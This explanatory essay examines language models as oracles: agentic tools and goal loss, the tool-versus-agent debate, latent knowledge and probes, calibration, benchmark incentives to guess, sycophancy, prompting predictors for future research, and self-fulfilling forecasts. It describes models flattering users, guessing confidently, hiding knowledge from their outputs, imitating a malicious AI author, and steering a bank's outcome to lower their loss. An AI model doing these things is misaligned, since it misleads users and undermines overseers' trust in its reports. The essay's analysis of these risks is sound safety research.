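Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, extends the oracle machines of computer science to systems of this kind. In Wang's theory, an ordinary AI oracle is stationary: whenever it receives the same query, it draws its response from the same probability distribution. An agentic oracle has at least one of two further capabilities:

- Autonomous goal-directed control, which means that it can break a goal into parts, query models or tools, evaluate the results, revise its plan and decide when to stop.
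- Access to an environment, such as files, databases or the web, which it may be able to change or only to read.

Either is enough. The phrase "agentic oracle" seems contradictory if an oracle acts only by answering, but Wang's criteria draw a different line:

| System | Agentic oracle? | Acts only by answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies directly, without tools | No | Yes |
| Plans, checks and revises its work before replying, without tools | Yes | Yes |
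| Reads files but cannot change them | Yes | Yes |
| Edits files and runs programs | Yes | No |

The difference between reading and writing matters because some actions are irreversible. If a stationary oracle gives a wrong answer, the user can usually just query it again. A system that can change its environment may make its goal impossible to achieve, such as by deleting the only copy of a file. Wang calls this goal loss and proves that it can limit the quality a system can achieve, however many queries it makes. For example, if a task needs 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of avoiding all such mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

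The user also sees less of the process. Wang notes that users of commercial systems such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code may not learn, even after a reply arrives, how its cost was divided among model calls, tool calls and retries. Someone who checks only the final reply may miss a harmful step along the way.

### The argument over tool AI

People argued over whether AI would take this course long before chatbots were common. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best. It has no overall goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

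On this account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always choose to build the tool. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software allowed this separation, and that people should therefore picture even AI with general intelligence as a tool by default. Building a tool differs from imprisoning a dangerous agent and letting it answer questions, because a tool would have no desires to restrain.

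One objection was that a system might have to act to gather data. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a copy of this part of the essay posted for discussion, replies that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, and that programmers could remove particular human checks once experience showed that the checked steps worked as intended. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed such systems as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum post from April 2023, summarises his reply as arguing that tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously the way AI would or should develop.

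Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a different objection, that agents would outcompete tools. One reason is economic. People want a system to do a task rather than advise them on it, and a human who approves every step slows the system down. If human decisions take up half of a process's time, even an infinitely fast machine can only make the process twice as fast. Human checking may also stop improving the results. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help.

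The second advantage is intelligence. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult a memory or a search engine should learn and answer better than one that can't. Gwern also gives a simple proof that agents can do at least as well as tools, because an agent that chooses not to act is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It is only about performance, so it doesn't refute the claim that tools are safer.

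Early developments supported Karnofsky's view that general ability does not require an agent. GPT-3 acquired its wide range of abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions. At the time of the April 2023 forum post on how the predictions had fared, the leading chatbots still did little except reply. Calculating and executing also remain separate, since the model writes commands and a line in the surrounding program runs them.

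Language models fit other parts of the tool description less well. Google Maps scores its routes by rules that its programmers can inspect, but a language model's recommendation comes from billions of parameters, and its written explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. A model without an overall goal can also still imitate agents. Gwern had thought the possibility of a tool containing dangerous planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate them.

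The economic prediction has held up best. Developers could have stopped at tools but built agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to customer demand and business sense. The prediction about intelligence was partly right. Reinforcement learning and tools have improved language models, as Gwern expected, but they build on abilities that came from predicting static text. Karnofsky once guessed that experts worried little about AI because they had the tool-agent distinction in mind. He gave up that explanation in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), but whether tools are safer is a separate question.

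### Current products and the first test

A current model without tools passes the test for an oracle because it acts only by answering. A chat app with web search almost passes. Searching is mostly reading, but every query sends text to another company's computers, and opening certain links can confirm an order or cancel a subscription. A memory feature moves the system slightly further from being an oracle, because it stores notes that will influence later replies. Codex and Claude Code fail the test when they edit files and run commands, which is what people use them for.

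A model's classification depends as much on its permissions as on the tools it is connected to. If a coding agent must wait for approval before each command, the user still decides whether the model's text is acted on, as with an oracle, provided that the user understands what the command will do.

Such a barrier tends to weaken as the system proves reliable. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said that people automating a task usually write a program that answers a question, then let it act with as little human input as possible once it answers reliably. Karnofsky's proposal for data collection allowed programmers to remove checks in much the same way, and Gwern expected users to check a tool less as they came to trust it. If a user switches off the approval step, the system changes from an adviser to a genie even though the model stays the same.

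## Whether the answers track what is true

A model that can only answer questions can still answer them wrongly. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Here the model seems to have had no useful information, since its dates differ so widely, but it replied as if it did. A model can also have false information, perhaps because a myth dominated its training text, and repeat it. Or it can have the right information and reply with something else. The user sees a wrong answer in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A model without information should decline to answer, one with false information needs better data, and one that doesn't give the right information it has needs different rewards.

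It isn't always clear whether a model has the information. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. As with parity, a model may be able to find the answer only after writing out some steps.

### Latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but may not report. The standard example is the camera and stolen diamond described earlier, which Hubinger and colleagues took from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues. Even if a screen hides the theft, anything in the vault could affect the picture later, so keeping track of the diamond can help a model predict what the camera will show. A model that did this would represent internally that the diamond is gone, but its output would not show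 it.

This matters most when someone uses the predictions to choose actions. A planner that picks the action predicted to put the happiest people on camera could pick one that only makes people look happy.

Training the system to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" may not solve the problem, because the people who label the training examples see only the picture.

| What happens | Label from a person watching the camera | Answer that reports the diamond's location | Answer that predicts the label |
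|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and screens the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

As long as nobody tampers with the camera, the two ways of answering earn the same reward, so training does not favour the truthful one. If the training data include a case with a screen, the label is wrong and training penalises the truthful answer. The same problem arises with a language model whenever a question is too hard for the raters to check.

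### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers can try to bypass the output with a probe, a small formula that reads the network's internal activity:

1. Run the model on many statements that the researchers know to be true or false.
2. For each statement, record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers, h.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that P(true) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.
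4. Test the formula on new statements, preferably about another subject.

Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about its accuracy and uncertainty. A user can also get such signals by asking the model in ordinary language how sure it is.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that producing valid text is harder than recognising it. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a high enough probability, then test the classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the classifier's. A model may thus be able to recognise many falsehoods of a kind it produces, although its own mistakes are probably harder to spot than the random errors used in the proof.

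Results from 2026 suggest that probes and similar methods can work in narrow settings. Tsvilodub and colleagues' readouts were probes of this kind, though they worked only on specially trained models. Amin corrected faulty outputs by changing a model's internal activity, which is stronger evidence than a successful readout because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) attributes guessing to a circuit that governs whether the model answers or abstains. If that is right, whether a model answers depends only partly on what it knows.

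None of this solves the problem of the diamond. Informed people agree on most statements that researchers can label with confidence, so a probe that seems to separate true from false may instead separate what people generally accept from what they reject. Testing it on statements that are true but widely disbelieved would help to tell which distinction it tracks, but nobody has labels for the questions where an oracle would be most valuable.

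### Calibration

A model without a firm answer can still be useful if it indicates how likely it is to be right. Suppose two models give the same answers to ten questions, six of them correct, but state different levels of confidence.

| Questions | Right answers | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 to 10 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 80% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches the share of questions it gets right. Model B is overconfident by 20 points on the first five questions and by 40 on the others. Its expected calibration error is the average gap, 30 points. A user who knew model B's record could correct for its overconfidence by reading "100%" as 80% and "80%" as 40%. Ten questions are far too few to measure calibration reliably, because even a model with an 80% chance of being right on each of five questions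 gets exactly four right only 41% of the time.

Log loss tends to make base models calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose a model gives 70% of its total probability to the texts it rates above a certain probability, but those texts make up only 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down to a total of 60%, and all others up to a total of 40%, would lower the average loss by about 0.02 nats. So no such gap can remain if training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this one.

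A model calibrated to text in this way is not always calibrated to truth. In the earlier health example, a base model that gives the myth a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated to the documents but states the myth more often than the truth. The difference should matter less for exam questions, because documents that contain them usually give the right answers.

Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which tested the model on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards, they matched less well.

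The reward formula from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6. If training rewards right answers with 1 point and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the best model under the formula gives A a probability of 0.92, which earns more reward even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

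Most users never see these probabilities and judge a model's confidence by the wording of its reply. Cheng and colleagues report that models tend not to express uncertainty, which makes people rely on them more, and that models rarely ask a clarifying question where a person would.

### Why models guess

A base model makes errors partly because it is trained to match its training text, but an assistant no longer has to match it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. This leaves the question of why assistants still guess after so much post-training.

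Their explanation is that developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. On most tests a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and silence is worth zero. If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

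| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers.

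Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank that answer below a fair answer with invented details. A model that always admits its uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

They propose that the main tests state the penalty in their instructions. They think special tests for invented facts would not be enough as long as the well-known tests reward guessing. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and developers would disagree over the right level. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

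The arithmetic proves only that guessing raises scores. How much this affects a model depends on how closely its training resembles the tests. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks often resembles them, since it usually rewards a correct answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. The explanation also implies that developers who reward caution should get more of it, and recent models differ enough in caution to suggest that this is possible.

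### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

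A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The company calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

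The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions.

In October 2026 the company released a new version of the test. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), this version dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates on it of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

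These rates do not measure how often a user gets a wrong answer, because that also depends on how much the model knows. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table below fills in the missing figures by simple arithmetic. The table includes Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy and net score according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

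| Model | Right, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Right, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4 | 96 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57 | 87 |

The last column leaves out partially correct answers, and rounding makes Fable's rate uncertain by about five points. Fable seems to have a higher hallucination rate than Opus, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess on. The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to believe a reply, and both Gemini models do best there.

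A low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. More reasoning can also raise the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at its high setting, perhaps because longer reasoning produces more plausible-looking answers.

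"Guess" is a loose word for what the measure counts, because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes, a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. A model that learned a falsehood, such as a myth in TruthfulQA, may repeat it with every internal sign of confidence. Teaching the model to decline when unsure would not remove that error.

Progress over the past year has been fast but uneven. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Only three models had a net score above zero. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Google's rate has since fallen from among the highest to the lowest. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for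 GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rate has since risen again with GPT-6.2 Astra, though on a revised set of questions.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. It also revised the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Rates of 2% and 51% can both be right for one model, since the result depends on how hard the questions are and which replies are counted in the denominator. Both sets of figures show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

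Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. The company's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and declines the rest. If the ranking adds the weighted scores, attempting one more question raises the model's overall score only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. This scoring is much closer to what Kalai and colleagues want than scoring that ignores wrong answers, but the test makes up only 15% of the ranking.

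### Agreeing with the user

Users can also shape an answer without meaning to. If someone writes "I'm fairly sure that Lloyd George was prime minister when the *Titanic* sank. Is that right?", the model may be more likely to agree. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Cheng and colleagues contrast it with traditional oracles, whose replies do not depend on what the person asking hopes for. A coin toss about a career, for example, is impartial, though it is a poor source of information.

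It can be reasonable for a model to shift somewhat towards the user's view. If a user says they just walked past a shop and it was closed, the model should believe them over an old list of opening hours. An unsupported opinion about a historical date is much weaker evidence, so a well-informed model should hardly change its answer.

Training on human ratings can produce the larger shift. In an invented example, a model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for the truth and 0.3 for a myth. When users express no view, raters give the truth an average reward of 0.8 and the myth 0.2. When users say they believe the myth, some raters go along with it, and the averages become 0.4 and 0.6. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the best model under the reward formula gives the truth 98% of the time to users who state no view and 46% of the time to those who say they believe the myth. The difference comes only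 from the expected approval, because the model has the same information in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues review several findings that suggest approval is an unreliable guide to quality. People have preferred AI advice even when experts rated it worse. Users have also given higher ratings to some conversations that left them less in control, such as those in which a model wrote the full text of a delicate personal message for them. Preference training uses judgments like these. But these studies concern advice and personal matters, so they are weak evidence of how much a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer about a date or a chemical formula.

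The effects on users are better documented. Sycophantic models can make people's attitudes more certain and more extreme without their noticing. After discussing a quarrel with such a model, people were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

Sycophancy also changes how much a user can learn from a reply. If a model agrees with 90% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that a user is right by only 1.5, while its disagreement divides them by four. A user can avoid much of the problem by asking who was prime minister without suggesting a name.

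### Aiming at truth and informing the asker

A guess can still aim at truth. A forecaster who has to name tomorrow's weather picks the most likely outcome, and a model rewarded for accuracy chooses answers in much the same way. So where a program can check the result, assistants come much closer than base models to passing the test of aiming at true answers. Training that rewards a person's approval aims at approval, which leads to truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. Sycophancy counts against a model on this test because the reply follows the user's opinion instead of the model's information.

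Guessing is a bigger problem for the requirement that answers inform the asker. If a guess looks exactly like a well-founded answer, the user cannot tell which one to act on. But a model that declines half of all questions also leaves the user uninformed. The best current assistants do inform their users much of the time. By the figures above, Claude Fable 5.2 is more useful than Gemini 4 Carbon when one wrong answer does less harm than three right answers do good, and Carbon is more useful when a wrong answer does more harm than that.

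## Prompts about futures and situations nobody has described

A text predictor can continue a document that doesn't exist yet. In the most ambitious use of this ability, a user writes the opening of a future paper that solves an open problem, and the model supplies the rest:

> Annals of Battery Science, March 2041
>
> A battery that holds ten times as much energy as lithium-ion: design and test results

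If the model could predict the 2041 issue, the user would have the design years early. Hubinger and colleagues examined this idea in 2023, mainly hoping to obtain future research on AI safety. But the heading shows only that somebody typed it, so the continuation depends on what the model infers about who wrote the text, when and why.

### The date, and whether the document is real

The battery paper dated 2041 could come from that year, or someone could have written it before the training data ended and made up the date. In the second case, the likely continuation contains only what a present-day writer could have invented.

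Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models of the time mostly wrote as if from the present. Even when told to write a text from the future, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present. They also asked an older version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same article with a later date. The pattern was irregular, though. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They were therefore only weakly confident that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

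Such a reading would be reasonable even though fictional papers are rare, because real ones almost never have such headings. Suppose that real papers outnumber fictional and spoof ones in the training data by 1,000 to 1, and that one in a billion real papers has a heading like the one above, perhaps because of a misprint, compared with one in 10,000 fictional ones. The odds that the paper is real are then 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴, or 1 to 100.

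A user can add evidence that rarely accompanies a spoof, such as news reports about the paper, technical reviews from different days and signed statements by other researchers. Developers could also train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts text later than any it has seen. But this would mostly train it to predict the very near future, which might not carry over to a gap of 15 years.

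Too much improbable evidence can also make a prompt look artificial. The training data contain prompts that people wrote for language models, and an elaborate file about a miraculous battery may resemble one of those more than anything real. The model is then likely to continue with more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably disguise a prompt, because some things are much easier to check than to fake. They thought it plausible that a model would recognise the prompt and still continue it as if it were genuine, but they were unsure.

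### When the likely author is an AI

If the model does treat the paper as a real one from 2041, an AI may well have written it by then. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess, where an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. GPT-3.5 once ended an essay on the future of AI with a line crediting it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the essay instead, it named "Sophia". The version they used was post-trained, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

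The inference gets stronger as the result gets more impressive. Suppose the model predicts that people will write 90% of battery papers in 2041 and AI systems will write 10%.

| What the heading announces | Share of human papers that report it | Share of AI papers that report it | Probability that an AI wrote the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slight improvement | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Twice the energy | 1% | 5% | 36% |
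| Ten times the energy | 0.001% | 0.5% | 98% |

For the last row, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the author is an AI as (0.10 × 0.005) / (0.10 × 0.005 + 0.90 × 0.00001) = 0.98. If one in ten AI authors has bad aims, regardless of what they report, the chance of getting such an author rises from 1% in the first row to almost 10% in the last.

The model would then write what an AI with bad aims would publish, perhaps a design with a hidden flaw or an argument meant to manipulate the reader. It could do this without having been trained on text by such an AI, as long as it could represent the possibility that one exists. It also wouldn't need to be superintelligent, since even a person who tried hard to imitate a malicious superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

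This makes the method circular as a way of reducing danger from AI. Predicting a future is dangerous if AIs with bad aims are likely in it. It is fairly safe if they are unlikely, but then there is less need for help from that future.

### Conditioning on human authors

Hubinger and colleagues mainly propose prompts that describe a world in which people do the work without powerful AI. A prompt might include news that a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, or even that a few researchers have carried on after a nuclear war. These events only have to be reasonably probable according to the model. If such news lowers the expected share of AI authors in the battery example from 10% to 0.1%, the chance that an AI wrote the paper on the tenfold improvement falls from 98% to 33%.

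This approach has a limit, because a powerful AI might already exist in secret and have faked all the evidence. Suppose the model assigns that a probability of one in a million, while the contents of the prompt would arise without fakery only one time in a billion. A hidden AI is then 1,000 times more likely than genuine evidence, assuming the AI would fake exactly what is in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no AI could foresee every prompt, which makes the limit somewhat less strict.

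They considered several other remedies and found problems with each:

| Proposal | Problem |
|---|---|
| Train only on text from before powerful AI | There is less text to learn from, so the model is less capable |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The filter has to catch all of it, and an AI could still influence what people write |
| Split the task into short pieces and predict each separately | Each run is another chance of getting an author with bad aims, and feeding one result into the next prompt makes that prompt less probable |
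| Describe a world where developers build AI safely | The user needs a good idea of which methods are safe |
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take that form |

Even if conditioning on human authors works, the model can only write what a human could have written. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what a group of very capable people could do in perfect conditions over a period such as five years. That is somewhat more than people achieve in practice, because the prompt can describe a more capable and better supported team than any that exists. A request for anything beyond that limit makes the model predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues also advise users not to ask for more than the model can deliver. A user could try less and less probable prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds risk without benefit.

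### A finished paper is in the wrong order

janus raised a separate objection, which would apply even if the author were certainly human and honest: a finished article is a poor order in which to work out a hard answer. The battery paper would name its materials in the abstract, so a base model that writes from top to bottom would have to answer before reasoning. The real authors would have written the abstract after years of failed designs.

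A laboratory notebook would be a better document to predict, because each entry can build on the failures recorded before it. But it would be far longer, and the model has less to learn from because people publish few notebooks.

### Forecasts of real events

Nobody can grade the 2041 paper yet, but researchers can score forecasts of nearer events. The test is fair only if the model could not have read the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' stated cut-off dates are unreliable, because a model's knowledge may extend a few months past them and later post-training data can reveal a little more. Events that happen after the model's release are safer to use.

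ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, scored as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language models were 0.017 points behind superforecasters and projected that they would catch up in November. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the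 final forecast.

The claim of parity has some weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the supposedly harder questions, which come from prediction markets and similar sites, are really matters of data. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price that came with each question, and 442 had done worse. A program that copied the price would have been hard to beat, though this applies to the superforecasters too.

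The forecasting website Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

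So language models can use what they know about the present to estimate what will happen next, at least over weeks or months. This supports the battery prompt less than it may seem to, because these systems search for evidence and reason about it rather than continue the text of next month's newspaper. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company and had been sceptical a year earlier, writes that forecasting agents are "no longer just roleplaying".

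A document also makes far more claims than a forecast does. If a predicted article contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 1% of the time. The scenarios that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, such as research after a chip shortage, also require conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow if something else happened. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

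### Models with early cut-offs

Researchers can test much longer forecasts by training a model only on old text and comparing its predictions with what happened. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Its log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events rose for events after the cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for its own model, TypewriterLM, while the loss of a Llama model trained on modern text stayed fairly flat. Some of the rise probably comes from new words and names rather than from surprising events.

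*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites earlier work showing that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that making the models larger does not fix this by itself.

The old-text models have a limited ability to handle situations that none of their documents describe. Levine and colleagues showed these models a few example programs in Python, a language created decades after the cut-off, and asked them to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

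Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this test, in which experts choose a past breakthrough and give a system only what people knew before it.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. TypewriterLM's cut-off is 1913, but it produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals whose later volumes were catalogued under the year the journal began. talkie can also give some details about the United Nations. Post-training can introduce modern habits too. Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to judge talkie's replies, and after this training a smaller version replied in listicles. Luo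 and colleagues avoided this by building the sample replies almost entirely from words in the old source texts. In their test of events before each model's cut-off, TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct further information for at most 6.2% of events, compared with 34.5% for talkie.

These projects also show the drawbacks of training only on text from before powerful AI. talkie did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap, and Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and differences in subject matter explain some of the rest. talkie's makers still relied on a modern AI to turn it into a conversation partner.

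### How far the 2023 analysis still applies

The analysis still applies to a base model prompted with a heading dated 2041, but leading developers now train their assistants to answer as AIs. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues called it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictor to predict an AI, but they also recognised a practical reason to do so, since a model that predicted a helpful human would tell users that it was human.

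Current models also don't need a heading from the future to produce new results. They now solve important open problems in mathematics, and the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right in a recent test, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). A model trained to reason can try an approach, find the mistake and start again before it states an answer, which largely meets janus's objection. Such training also avoids a handicap that Hubinger and colleagues considered serious, which is that a model predicting what a human would write divides a problem into steps that suit a human. Reinforcement learning can favour whatever steps work for the model.

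These results make the ceiling on human authors a poor guide to what language models can achieve. They don't refute it, because it was a limit on what a user could safely get by prompting a pure predictor. They also change the hazard. A user of a pure predictor could hope to get a safer author by changing the prompt, but if post-training has produced an agent with its own goals, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that a different prompt would stop it from pursuing them.

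In either case, checking the answer helps if a reliable check exists. A computer can verify a formal proof without information about its author, so the proposal to accept only such proofs now looks more useful for mathematics than it did in 2023. A battery design takes longer to check, because someone has to build the battery. Hubinger and colleagues most wanted a plan to make powerful AI safe, but nobody has a comparable test for such a plan.

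## Predictors trained to have no stake in their answers

Some forecasts affect the events they predict. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on its effect, so a system rewarded only for accuracy can have a reason to choose answers for their effects, which an oracle is not supposed to do.

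### A forecast that moves the bank

Suppose that an oracle publishes a probability p that a bank will fail this month, and that customers' reactions make the real chance

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If the oracle publishes 0.3, the chance becomes 0.34, so the forecast is wrong as soon as people have read it. Only a forecast of 0.5 is still right after publication. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

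Now suppose that the oracle's score is its log loss on what happens to the bank. The loss it should expect is

L(p) = −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.460 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.501 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.501 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.460 |

The honest forecast has the worst score in the table. Log loss falls when the forecast is closer to the real chance, but it also falls when the outcome becomes easier to predict. Publishing 0.9 instead of 0.5 makes the forecast slightly wrong, which adds 0.03 to the loss. It also raises the chance of failure from 50% to 82%, which subtracts 0.22 because the outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster that minimizes log loss will therefore steer the outcome, and its loss is lowest when it publishes a forecast near 0.04 or 0.96.

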